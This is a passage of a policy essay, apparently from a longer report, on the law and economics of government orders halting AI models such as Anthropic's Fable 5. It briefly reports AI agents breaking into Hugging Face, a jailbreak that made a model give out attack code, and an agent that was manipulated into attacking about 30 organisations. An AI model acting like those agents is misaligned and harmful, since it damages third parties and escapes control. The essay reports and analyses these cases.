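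The worry is realistic, because a federal trial judge in California examined the facts closely and found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. A company challenging an order under the Kill Switch Act would instead go straight to the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the Pentagon's other order against Anthropic in September. Appeals courts normally review an agency's decision on the evidence the agency has collected, so a hidden motive is difficult to expose.

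Congress could reduce the risk without slowing orders down by requiring the Secretary to put the evidence in writing when issuing the order, and to show that a milder measure would not work, as California proposes. It could also define "high-stakes context", a phrase left unexplained in the loss-of-control definition. But the narrower the definition, the more likely the next incident is to fall outside it, as the one at Hugging Face may have done.

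## What do free speech, due process and privacy rights require?

Officials acting under a suitable statute can still lose in court, because the US Constitution limits how the government may use its powers. The First Amendment protects speech, the Fifth requires the federal government to follow a fair procedure when it takes away liberty or property, and the Fourth restricts searches. These rights matter more when officials use export controls, as they did against Anthropic in June 2026. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A developer therefore has to argue that the department violated the Constitution or went beyond its statute altogether.

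### Whose speech does a halt restrict?

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a chatbot's answers count as speech, as Mark and Scher point out, so lawyers have to argue from older cases. A developer would probably start with the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him. It held that source code can be speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion. By then those rules were part of the EAR, the regulations that the Commerce Department later used against Anthropic. The court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never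 happened. Lawyers can still use the reasoning in *Bernstein*, but courts don't have to follow it.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges must also consider what the code does when it runs.

Mark and Scher think these cases protect the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, but probably not its weights. Engineers read and discuss algorithms, but nobody can discuss trillions of numbers one by one. Weights are instructions to a machine, like the object code that the *Bernstein* panel left out of its ruling. A researcher who publishes weights so that others can study them might reply that scientists communicate this way too. A company that keeps its weights secret and sells access would have a weaker case for that argument.

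Such a company could instead claim that training a model to answer in a certain way is an editorial choice. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social-media companies as speakers when they select posts under their own content rules. Justice Barrett doubted whether the same holds when a company leaves the judgement to an AI system.

Users have a stronger free-speech claim than the developer. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's output as an amplified form of its user's speech, even if the model distorts what the user meant. Readers also have rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The case helps people who want to read a machine's output, because the readers won even though the foreign authors had no free-speech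 rights of their own.

The best-known ruling on chatbots, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), is more cautious. A mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. The company asked a federal trial court in Florida to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. The judge allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which left the question open. The case was also about compensation for past harm, and a court might protect users more if the government wanted to switch off a service for everyone.

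Foreigners outside the United States have no First Amendment rights, so many of the people covered by the June order could not have made any of these arguments. American users could have, but the government would have answered that it never barred them and that Anthropic chose to cut them off. That answer is weaker if officials knew that Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. According to the Harvard Law Review, Legion, the legal-software company that sued over the order, also claimed that Fable's answers were "informational materials", which the sanctions law IEEPA exempts. A judge who accepted a statutory argument like that could avoid the constitutional question.

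### Dangerous function or dangerous words?

If an order restricts speech, the judge asks whether the government objects to the content of that speech. If so, the order must usually survive strict scrutiny, which means it must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than that interest requires. An order aimed at something other than content faces intermediate scrutiny, so it must serve an important interest and not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

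Courts have often upheld restrictions on software because of what the software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit let film studios stop a magazine from posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The program expressed ideas to programmers, but the law was aimed at its ability to unlock discs. Mark and Scher also cite cases about exporting nuclear simulation software and sharing designs for untraceable guns. They conclude that judges who uphold such restrictions do so because they accept the government's interest in what the software can do, whether or not they consider the software speech.

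Much depends on what officials order an AI developer to disable. An order to stop agents from connecting to outside computers concerns conduct and should be the easiest to defend. An order to block all answers about exploiting software would probably face strict scrutiny because it singles out a subject. Shutting down the whole model singles out no subject, but it silences every harmless conversation. Oddly, the narrower order to block one subject therefore faces a harder test than a full shutdown. A sensible judge would probably allow for this, since strict scrutiny itself favours narrow measures.

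Government limits on speech can survive strict scrutiny when the danger is serious enough. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to use international law, without requiring the government to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning would support limits on help with biological weapons, but that some judges may find loss of control over AI too abstract. They were writing in 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a judge would now have a real incident to consider.

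*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is the strongest recent precedent for the government. The Supreme Court upheld, without dissent, a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the law restricted speech but applied intermediate scrutiny, because the government's concern that China could collect data on 170 million Americans did not depend on what they watched or posted. The justices stressed that their ruling was narrow. It concerned a company under a foreign adversary's control, and Congress had given it 270 days to find a buyer.

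A letter from a cabinet secretary to an American developer differs on each of those points. The June order was also motivated more by content than the TikTok law was, because officials feared that Fable's answers would give attack code to people who asked for it. Officials could reply that working attack code is more a tool than a message, which is the argument that succeeded in *Corley*.

### When is a halt a prior restraint?

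A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it happens, and American courts rarely allow one. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that a court could stop publication only if it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1979 a judge in Wisconsin blocked a magazine article that claimed to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, and it would likewise have to give up on blocking a model whose weights were already online.

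An order can silence a speaker without being a prior restraint. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials wanted to close an adult bookshop for a year because customers were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court found no free-speech problem because the closure had nothing to do with the books. An order to halt agents that are breaking into hospitals would be similar, because officials would object to the break-ins whatever the agents wrote. An order to halt a model because it explains how to break into hospitals would be much closer to censorship.

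A licensing scheme can also be a prior restraint, because people may not speak until an official agrees. Mark and Scher say such a scheme needs clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The June letter required a licence but set no standard for granting one and no deadline for a decision. If a court treated access to Fable as speech and the order as a restriction on content, the letter would probably fail. A licensing rule that doesn't depend on content needs fewer safeguards, though it still needs standards that limit the official's discretion. Mark and Scher think Congress could write a constitutional approval scheme for new models, which would mostly need procedural safeguards.

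### "Voluntary" requests to withdraw a model

Officials can ask a company to act instead of ordering it to. Critics call this jawboning when the company cannot safely refuse. The leading case is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, New York's top insurance regulator, of telling insurers that she would overlook their unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not threaten it to punish or suppress speech they dislike. To distinguish persuasion from threats, judges consider the official's tone and regulatory power, any mention of bad consequences, and whether the company took the words as a threat.

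The 90-minute ultimatum to Anthropic on 12 June was plainly coercive. It is less clear whether the later request to OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 was coercive too. Nobody has reported a threat, but officials may not have needed one so soon after the order against Anthropic. The Cato Institute argues that Emil Michael's talk of using export controls again could turn formally voluntary agreements into forced ones.

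The government can reasonably respond that *Vullo* forbids coercion meant to suppress speech, and an official who wants a security flaw repaired may not care what anyone says. A blunt phone call about a dangerous jailbreak may also protect the public sooner than any formal order, and it leaves the company free to suggest a smaller fix. A court should accept a call in which the official describes the evidence and asks for a pause. It should be much more suspicious if the official also brings up the company's public statements or an unrelated investigation.

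Users would find it hard to sue over such a call. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people whose posts had been removed from social media blamed pressure from the White House. The Supreme Court dismissed their case because they could not show that this pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals. A customer who lost access to a model after a private conversation would have the same difficulty.

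### Punishing a critic

A halt can also be unlawful because of the government's motive. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained the test when it ruled for Anthropic against the Pentagon in August. A company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway, not merely that it could have.

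The Pentagon argued that it would have acted over the contract dispute alone. Judge Rita Lin rejected this partly because the same contract restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone questioning Anthropic's loyalty. Nobody raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The government's own memorandum also listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the designation. At the hearing, Lin asked whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would be unconstitutional, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

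The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and suffered harm. But it found "no causal connection" between the two, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It blamed the failed negotiations instead. Lin's reading of the motive is more convincing, given what the memorandum contained. Still, a company's public position is hard to separate from its bargaining position when both are about the same contract term.

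The government could more easily defend itself against a claim of retaliation after a real incident. If a model had attacked a hospital, officials could credibly say that they would have stopped it whatever its developer had said about the President. Criticising the government does not make a developer immune from regulation. The developer's best evidence of retaliation would be unequal treatment, such as a rival that kept running a model with the same fault. It would also want the officials' emails. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that Lin said in July that the record had "gotten worse for the government" after emails between Michael and Anthropic's chief executive came out.

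Courts have no settled rule for cases in which officials cite national security but seem to have another reason. Just Security describes two Supreme Court decisions with different outcomes. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court upheld a travel ban and deferred to the President on security despite his hostile remarks about Muslims. A year later, in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, it rejected the official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived.

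Civil-liberties groups want judges to examine the evidence closely. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supporting Anthropic in California, and ACLU and CDT (2026) filed a brief supporting it in Washington. Writing about AI policy more generally, the Cato Institute fears that a President could remove a model from the market because he considers it "too woke", and then call it a security risk. It notes that the Federal Trade Commission already intends to treat ideological bias in AI as a possible form of consumer deception.

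The strongest reply is that judges are badly placed to second-guess the government's assessment of a technical danger during an emergency, and that a mistaken ruling in the company's favour may be impossible to undo. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, when the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's order, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI in wartime. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security", but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty of relying on a supplier that wants control over lawful military uses.

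This reply justifies deference to officials about how dangerous a model is, but does little to justify it about their motives. Judges routinely examine motives, and they need no technical knowledge to read an official's emails.

### Acting first and holding the hearing later

The government may sometimes act before it hears from the person affected. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten, and the warehouse wanted a hearing first. The Supreme Court ruled that the city could seize and destroy the food without one, even though the warehouse could have kept it frozen in the meantime. The owner could sue afterwards if the food had been fit to eat.

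Outside such emergencies, judges use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. They weigh the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much that risk would fall with better procedures, and the government's interest in avoiding the delay and cost those procedures would add.

The California court applied this test to the Pentagon's designation. It accepted that real urgency can excuse a late hearing, for example when officials freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. Without such urgency, the government must tell an American company what it plans to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply at least in writing. The D.C. Circuit had applied the same rule in August to Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. Yet a month later it excused the Pentagon from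 giving Anthropic advance notice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the judges cited urgency, because war with Iran began within days of the dispute, and noted that Anthropic did get a chance to respond.

For the June order, the *Mathews* factors favor different sides. Anthropic stood to lose its two newest products, which is a serious private interest. The government could answer that nobody has a guaranteed right to trade with foreign countries, as courts have accepted for more than a century. That would weaken Anthropic's claim about customers in France but would help less against a claim about foreign engineers in the company's own offices.

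The risk of a mistake was high because whether a jailbreak gives attackers anything new is a technical question that the developer understands best. Without the company's help, officials can make serious errors, as the Pentagon did when it wrongly believed that Anthropic could disable Claude remotely. In June, Anthropic said that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Officials could have written even a two-page summary of the evidence in an afternoon, which would have given Anthropic something specific to answer.

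The government's interest in acting quickly depends on whether attackers already had the jailbreak. If they did, even a day's delay could have been harmful. But officials had no reason to surprise the company, because a developer gains little from a few hours' notice, whereas a terrorist group warned of an asset freeze can move its money. Lack of time was therefore the only good reason to deny the company a chance to reply first, and that reason weakens with each day that passes.

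A court would probably have allowed the government to act on 12 June before holding a hearing. The following two weeks are harder to defend. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court allowed the state to suspend him without a hearing, but ruled against it because it had not guaranteed him a prompt one afterwards. The government could argue that its meetings with Anthropic gave the company a real opportunity to respond, but the officials in those meetings had issued the order themselves and had no deadline for deciding whether to keep it.

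Customers have even less protection. Legion claimed in its complaint that Fable was "integral to building and operating its platform" (quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). But in *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's funding, because the government had acted against the home and the residents' loss was indirect. A court would probably treat a halted model's users the same way.

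### Prompts, logs and user identities

After an incident, investigators may want to know who used the model and what they asked it. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets different conditions for obtaining different kinds of data. Congress wrote it for email and remote computing, so how it applies to chatbots is uncertain, but investigators who follow it face fairly little legal risk.

| Data | Usual legal route | What investigators need |
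|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, connection times | Subpoena | Relevance to an investigation |
| Other account records without the text of conversations | Court order | Specific facts showing relevance to a criminal investigation |
| Prompts and answers | Search warrant | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime |
| Data a company volunteers in an emergency | None | The company's good-faith belief that someone may die or suffer serious injury |

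The Fourth Amendment gives investigators reason to get a warrant for prompts even if the act does not apply. For decades, courts held that people lose their privacy rights in records they give to a company. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited that rule. The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant, and the Supreme Court held that the FBI needed one because the records revealed so much about his life. The government could argue that chatbots differ because people choose what to type, whereas a phone reports its location automatically. But people also choose what to write in emails, and appeals-court precedent requires a warrant for their contents. Someone's conversations with a chatbot about illness, debt or marriage may reveal more about them than their location records would.

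The emergency exception would cover a user who seems to be planning a poisoning, but it would not clearly cover one who is hacking a bank to steal money, because nobody's life is at risk. A company may also disclose messages to protect its own property or service, which could cover an attack on the developer.

The act has another gap. Its limits on sharing users' data apply to a remote computing service only if the service is barred from accessing that data for anything except storage and processing. A developer whose terms let it train new models on conversations might therefore not be covered. It could then voluntarily give the government users' prompts even when there is no emergency, unless its own privacy promises or another law prevented it.

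After a loss of control, there may be no suspected crime to support a warrant. In the Hugging Face incident this mattered less, because the agents belonged to OpenAI and their logs mostly recorded OpenAI's own test. If a similar incident involved agents working for thousands of customers, the records of the attack would be mixed with those customers' private work.

Investigators may also start without a suspect and ask for every user who tried a particular jailbreak. The company might have to search millions of innocent conversations to find them, and a judge could refuse a warrant that broad. The company can search its own logs without a warrant, and Anthropic promised in June to report patterns of misuse to officials, which it can usually do without naming anyone. But if officials direct a company's search, a court may treat the company as their agent and apply the Fourth Amendment.

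AI makes broad searches more tempting because a model can read more conversations than any team of detectives. Anthropic made a similar point when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance. The California court recorded the company's argument that existing law was not written for what AI can now do with data about Americans.

Keeping logs longer would help to reconstruct incidents that go unnoticed for weeks, but it would also leave more sensitive information for hackers to steal and lawyers to demand. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because news publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case that did not involve those users. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve a model's activity records after an emergency order. This is easier to justify than storing everyone's conversations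 indefinitely, because it responds to a single incident. Developers can also keep less revealing records. For example, the version of Claude made for national-security users records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

### Checking users' nationality

An order that depends on nationality requires a company to identify its users, even when it suspects none of them. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to list which employees and contractors could reach the two models, including through software that sent requests to the models automatically. Checking nationality reliably for a public chatbot would require collecting passports or similar documents from millions of people, which would end anonymous use.

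These checks are also easy to get wrong. The EAR generally does not treat refugees and people with asylum in the United States as foreign persons, so a company that admits only holders of American passports or green cards would exclude people the rules allow. Federal employment law also limits discrimination by citizenship, except where another law requires it. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of making permanent residents show a foreign passport as part of its export-control checks.

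A constitutional challenge to the nationality rule itself would be difficult. Foreigners living in the United States have rights to free speech and equal treatment, but courts give the federal government much more freedom than the states to treat them differently from citizens. The better objection is that nationality is a poor guide to danger, since an American criminal was more likely to use the jailbreak on Fable than a Canadian lawyer was. Lutnick's second letter was better in this respect because it approved whole organisations.

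### The European test of proportionality

European judges would spend less time on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, because Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive information as well as impart it, and the European Court of Human Rights has long applied it to companies and to the technical means of communication. A government that restricts this freedom must have a basis in law and a legitimate aim, such as national security or preventing crime, and must show that the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Article 8, which protects private life, sets a similar test. To judge proportionality, British courts ask whether the aim is important enough to justify the restriction, whether the measure serves that aim, whether something less intrusive would have worked, and whether the benefits outweigh the harm to the people affected.

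In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court wanted to block one website hosted by Google. The authorities said they could do this only by blocking every site on the same service, including the site of a doctoral student who had done nothing wrong. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation, partly because the Turkish court had not considered a narrower measure or the effect on other users. An order that names foreigners but disconnects everyone would raise the same objection.

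The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Bank Mellat v. HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013) is an even closer comparison. The Treasury had ordered British financial firms to stop dealing with an Iranian bank because the bank might help Iran's nuclear programme. The judges ruled against the order because the Treasury had given the bank no chance to respond beforehand. They also found it arbitrary to single out one bank when others posed a similar risk. Anthropic could have made both complaints in June, if it was right that rival models could do the same things.

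Nationality rules would face a harder test in Britain than in the United States. In 2004 the House of Lords ruled against the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects, partly because British citizens who posed the same threat remained free. Longer data retention is also harder in the EU. Its Court of Justice has ruled that governments can make telecoms companies keep everyone's communications records for national security only during a serious threat, for a limited time and under independent review.

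The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights applies a similar proportionality test to the European Commission and gives people a right to be heard before an EU body takes a measure against them. A developer could invoke that right if the Commission used its new emergency power over AI models. In the *Kadi* case (2008), the Court of Justice accepted that officials could freeze a terrorism suspect's assets without warning, but held that they had to give him their reasons as soon as possible afterwards.

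A European government can still act quickly. Judges give national authorities considerable freedom on security, and the Convention requires states to protect people's lives from a known and immediate danger. If a model were attacking hospitals and nothing narrower would stop it, officials could justify cutting off every user for a few hours. They would have to restore access for harmless uses once it was safe.

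## What does halting a model cost the economy and national security?

To judge whether a halt is proportionate, officials need to estimate the harm it would do. The developer loses sales, its customers lose a tool they use for work, and people who depend on those customers' work may suffer too. A halt meant to protect national security can also damage it. The 18-day suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 probably cost the economy little, because Fable was only three days old and customers could use other models. Halting a model that businesses had relied on for a year, with no good substitute, would cost far more.

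### Who loses what

Suppose a firm pays $100 a day for a model that saves it $500 of staff time, leaving it $400 better off. If officials halt the model and the firm switches to a rival model that costs the same but saves only $450, the firm is $50 a day worse off. The $100 the developer loses in sales goes to the rival's developer, so society loses about $50 a day. If there were no rival, the firm would lose its $400 gain and the developer its $100 in sales. Society would then lose $500 a day, less whatever the developer saves by not running the model.

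The developer loses $100 in revenue in both cases. That is twice the real loss when a rival exists and about a fifth of it when none does, so revenue is a poor measure of social cost. It leaves out people who use a free version, and patients or passengers who depend on a customer's work. It can also overstate the loss, because customers may do the work a week later.

### What interruptions have cost so far

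Anthropic's accounts show little clear sign of the suspension. Revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about $11.56 billion in the second, which included almost the whole suspension. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives $16.96 billion for the third quarter. Quarterly growth slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent, but Fable was back on sale from the first day of the third quarter. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to other causes, including users' dislike of several Claude models, Fable's data-retention rules and strong competition from OpenAI. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) adds that demand may be nearing saturation.

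Some customers may still have left because of the suspension. Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public warns that similar government actions could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that customers left.

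More detailed evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service developers use to send requests to many companies' models. A blog post, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), calculates that Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of Fable's release to 17.6 per cent in the last full week of the suspension. The amount of text Anthropic's models handled fell by only about 5 per cent, and was over a fifth higher than in the week before Fable came out. OpenRouter's users switch models easily, so they may have left faster than a large bank would. The post also cites the research firm Forrester, which expected limited direct losses because companies had not had time to build Fable into their systems.

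The best measurements of what users lose come from an older halt. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority took action against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. Researchers compared Italian programmers with programmers abroad, using records from GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian developers' productivity fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban and then returned to normal. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that developers affiliated with an organisation were about half as likely to publish a new software release in the first two working days, but soon recovered. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no systematic effect on experienced programmers' overall output, while less experienced programmers briefly produced more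 and better work.

These papers' findings differ partly because they measure different things over different periods. Together they suggest that losing ChatGPT in 2023 caused modest disruption. The same ban could well do more damage now, because companies let AI agents carry out whole tasks that no employee is ready to take over.

Failures of ordinary software show how much damage an outage can do when people have nothing to switch to. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, with healthcare and banking the worst affected. In November 2026, a Microsoft outage disrupted American government offices, as well as banks and medical organisations in several countries, according to CNews' *Дальше будет хуже* (2026), a Russian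 article based partly on New York Times reporting. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that Microsoft blamed a network upgrade and said AI was not involved. Halting an AI model would do similar damage only if people relied on it in their daily work as much as they rely on Windows or Outlook.

### What makes a halt cheaper

The June suspension cost less because Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online. Switching models still takes some work. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check their data-handling rules and promises to clients before sending work to another model. A company can do much of this in advance by testing a fallback model.

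Having a second provider protects customers if officials halt everything one developer sells. The OpenRouter figures suggest that some users can switch very quickly. On 16 and 17 June, traffic to GLM-5.1, an older Chinese model, jumped to about four or five times its usual level, then collapsed as GLM-5.2 replaced it. *Quantitative Analysis* could not establish whether developers switched manually or their software switched automatically.

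Backup models are less reliable when many customers need them at once. If one jailbreak works on several leading models, officials may halt all of them, including customers' backups. The remaining providers may also lack the computing capacity to serve everyone.

Officials can reduce the disruption further by restricting only the dangerous function. Since Fable returned in July, Anthropic has sent some blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Users have complained that Fable also blocks basic biology questions, but this is much less disruptive than losing Fable altogether. If Anthropic had been able to reroute every security-related request on 12 June, most customers could have kept working while the company built a better filter.

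### A break-even rule

A simple rule can help officials compare the cost of a halt with the harm it might prevent. They should halt the model if:

p × H × e > c × T + S

- p is the chance that the model causes serious harm during the halt period if nobody stops it.
- H is the size of that harm in dollars.
- e is the share of the harm that a halt would prevent.
- c is the cost of the halt per day.
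- T is the number of days it lasts.
- S is the damage that the halt itself does to security, also in dollars.

Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic revenue surges to over US$11.5 billion in Q2* (2026). That is about $129 million a day. The controls lasted 18 days, according to the dates in *The Law of Stop* (2026). This example also assumes a harm of $10 billion, half of which a halt would prevent, and no security loss. These assumptions are not estimates of the June danger.

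If a halt stopped all of Anthropic's revenue, it would cost about $2.3 billion. It would prevent up to $5 billion of harm, so it would be worthwhile only if p were above about 46 per cent. If it stopped a fifth of the revenue, it would cost about $460 million and be worthwhile only if p were above about 9 per cent. A fifth is closer to what happened in June, when most of Anthropic's models stayed online. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell by about 15 per cent of its earlier level, although traffic is only a rough guide to revenue.

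The answer is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Case | Cost of the halt | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|
| All revenue stops | $2.3 billion | 46% |
| A fifth of revenue stops | $0.46 billion | 9% |
| A fifth stops, but attackers can mostly use other models (e = 0.1) | $0.46 billion | 46% |
| A fifth stops, and defenders lose $1 billion (S = $1 billion) | $1.46 billion | 29% |
| A fifth stops, and the possible harm is $100 billion | $0.46 billion | 1% |

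A $10 billion harm is about as large as the damage from NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack that spread around the world in 2017 and that the White House considered the costliest in history. If such an attack happened once a decade, the chance of one occurring in any 18-day period would be about 0.5 per cent. To raise that chance to 9 per cent, a model would have to make such an attack nearly 20 times as likely. The past is a weak guide because AI makes attacks cheaper, but officials who claim a risk that high should have strong evidence for it.

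Officials also don't have to decide on the first evening how long the halt will last. A one-day halt costs about $26 million if a fifth of revenue stops, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a $10 billion harm that day is above about 0.5 per cent. It also gives officials time to find out how serious the weakness is, a benefit the rule doesn't count. Each morning they can apply the rule again using what they have learned, ignoring what the halt has already cost. This makes a short pause much easier to justify than an 18-day suspension on the same initial evidence.

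### What a halt takes from attackers

The value of e depends on what attackers could do without the halted model. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, though only a few of the break-ins succeeded. It also cites tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which the best public model of early 2026 completed more than half of a simulated attack on a company, for about £65 per attempt. Taking such a tool away from attackers can be worth a lot, but a developer that can identify their accounts can block them without halting the model for everyone else.

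A halt achieves little if other models are just as useful to attackers. Semafor's *Anthropic's conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reports that experts who argued Anthropic's case to the White House said Fable was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in code. Semafor considered this argument awkward given Anthropic's image as the company that takes danger most seriously. But if the experts were right, Fable gave attackers little in June that other models didn't, and the case for halting it alone was weak.

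Attackers forced to fall back on an open-weight model would have been worse off. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. In a test on 41 recent browser weaknesses, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the most capable closed models did so in about 20 cases. In a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Halting all the leading closed models would therefore have hindered the most ambitious attackers, at least that summer. However, the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the gap would have been smaller for attackers who could not get around them.

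### What a halt takes from defenders

Defenders use the same abilities to find weaknesses before criminals do. When Mythos 5 went offline, organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing went at least two weeks without a tool for securing their own software. A cybersecurity researcher quoted by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order an "own goal" because Amazon's testers had asked Fable the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

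Two weeks without Mythos may have mattered less than this suggests, because many defenders already know of more weaknesses than they can fix. Microsoft published more than 1,400 fixes in October 2026, about ten times its usual number, according to CNews. Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If so, a short break in searching would do very little harm to an overstretched hospital, but more to a software maker partway through repairing a flaw, especially if attackers already knew about it.

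Government users can lose access too. The Pentagon said in mid-June, according to Fortune, that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, so up to a third may still have relied on them. The move followed an earlier dispute with the company, but it shows that a large user can reduce its dependence within months.

A halt that depends on nationality can last longer because it bars foreign engineers who could help repair the model. Anthropic's foreign employees had to wait two weeks for an exemption. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had stressed to the government that building AI requires talented people from around the world, according to a report by The Information relayed in Zhao Ying's *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8"意义重大"* (2026). Rozenshtein warns that such controls could make it very difficult for American developers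 to attract foreign staff in the long run.

### Can allies still rely on American models?

Allied governments and companies lost the models without warning and, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, had no contractual remedy. The R Street Institute calls the order an "effective advertisement" for countries to build their own AI or find other partners. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* expects some countries to turn to Chinese models. CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank, claims that European and Asian customers are already looking for more reliable suppliers. The Council on Foreign Relations says slower adoption could hurt AI investment, which depends on customers adopting the technology quickly.

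These are mostly predictions, and Anthropic's sales have not collapsed. But lost trust would show up slowly in revenue, because a foreign ministry may keep using Claude for years while it pays for a replacement. Few countries could build a full replacement. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier models, and the cost of training a leading one at least doubles each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. They therefore suggest that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, keep open-weight models in reserve and share computing power with their neighbours.

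The American government could limit the damage fairly easily by promising allies that a security order would exempt their hospitals and cyber-defence agencies unless those users were the danger. This would also reduce S in the break-even rule, because the people protecting important systems would keep their tools during a halt.

### Does pausing help China?

Opponents of halts often argue that they help China, either because customers move to Chinese models or because American developers lose their technical lead.

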